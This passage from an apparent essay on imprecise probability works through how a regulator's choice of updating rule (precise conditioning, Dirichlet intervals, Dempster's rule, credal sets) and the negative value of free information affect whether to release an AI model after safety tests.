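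Evidence about the evaluators can matter more than either choice. With the record of 9 passes among 12 unsound evaluations, precise conditioning gave 0.51, and the imprecise Dirichlet model gave [0.432, 0.581]. The regulator would hold the model under both methods, because even the top of the interval is below the 2/3 needed for release. To reach 2/3 by precise conditioning, the regulator would have to believe that about 65% of similar models are safe before reading either report. Dempster's rule gives 0.692, which is enough for release, only because it ignores the record of unsound evaluations.

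The threshold also determines whether the choice of rule affects the decision. Tammet and colleagues point out that rules that give quite different probabilities can lead to identical decisions at a threshold of 1/2, so a test that counts only correct decisions at that threshold could miss the difference. For A and B, both ends of Dempster's interval are above 1/2, so either end would have given the same decision at that threshold.

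### When a free test looks harmful

Judging a credal set by its worst case creates a problem over time. Suppose the regulator requires a lower limit of at least 0.85, perhaps because a safe release gains 3 and an unsafe one loses 17, so that release is worth 20p − 17. In the earlier example of a test of unknown relevance, the probability of safety before the test is 0.9, so release is worth 1 and the regulator approves it. After either result the lower limit is 0.8, so release is worth −1 in the worst case and the regulator withholds approval, which is worth 0. Since taking the test always leads to 0 and skipping it is worth 1, the regulator would refuse the test even if taking it used no resources, and would give up as much as 1 to prevent it.

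Someone with a single probability function never has this reason to refuse free information, because they can always ignore it and act as they would have anyway. The worst-case regulator can't, because once the result is known, they judge release by the worst case for that result alone. Before the test, the plan "release only if the model passes" has a worst expected value of −0.5, in the case where every unsafe model passes. "Release only if the model fails" is also worth −0.5 at worst, in the opposite case. But both cases cannot be true, and the plan to release either way is worth exactly 1 under every function.

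*Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, by Kops and Pasichnichenko, found experimentally that information can have a negative value for people when it destroys this kind of protection, and that its value is correlated with their aversion to ambiguity. A dislike of complexity could not explain the results. Refusing the information is therefore understandable, but it is still a poor policy for a safety regulator, because its approval would depend on not having seen the information.

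Economists have proposed two main remedies. One, from Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), is to apply Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set, chosen so that the original plan still looks best. After a pass, the regulator could keep only the functions that give "safe" a probability of at least 0.85, and after a failure it could keep a different selection. This preserves the plan to release. But beliefs after the test then depend on what the regulator had intended to do, so two regulators with the same evidence and the same starting opinions could end up with different intervals.

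The other remedy changes the credal set before the test. Kovach describes Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's rectangularity condition, which in effect requires the set to include every combination of the probabilities possible after each result. In the example, the set would have to allow "safe" to be 0.8 after a pass and also 0.8 after a failure. The interval before the test would then already be [0.8, 1], and the regulator would hold from the start. Full conditioning, maximum likelihood and Kovach's compromise all agree on such sets. But this consistency requires discarding the well-supported figure of 0.9, and the set has to fit one sequence of tests fixed in advance.

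A regulator could also commit to the plan before the test and follow it whatever the result. That preserves the value of 1 but makes the test pointless for this decision. Finding out more about the test is usually better. The next table shows the worst expected value of taking the test and then acting on the updated interval, compared with 1 for releasing without the test.

| What the regulator knows about the test | After a pass | After a failure | Worst expected value |
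|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hold | Hold | 0 |
| Safe models are at least as likely to pass as unsafe ones | Release | Hold | 0.5 |
| Passing is independent of safety | Release | Release | 1 |
| At most 20% of unsafe models pass | Release | Hold | 1.1 |

Knowing that a pass does not count against safety removes the dilation, but the regulator should still refuse the test. If the test is worthless, holding back the half of the models that fail it blocks good releases for no benefit. The test is worth using only if the regulator knows that fewer than 25% of unsafe models pass it. Testing eleven independently chosen models known to be unsafe would be enough to check this. If 25% or more of unsafe models passed, the chance that all eleven fail would be below 5%.
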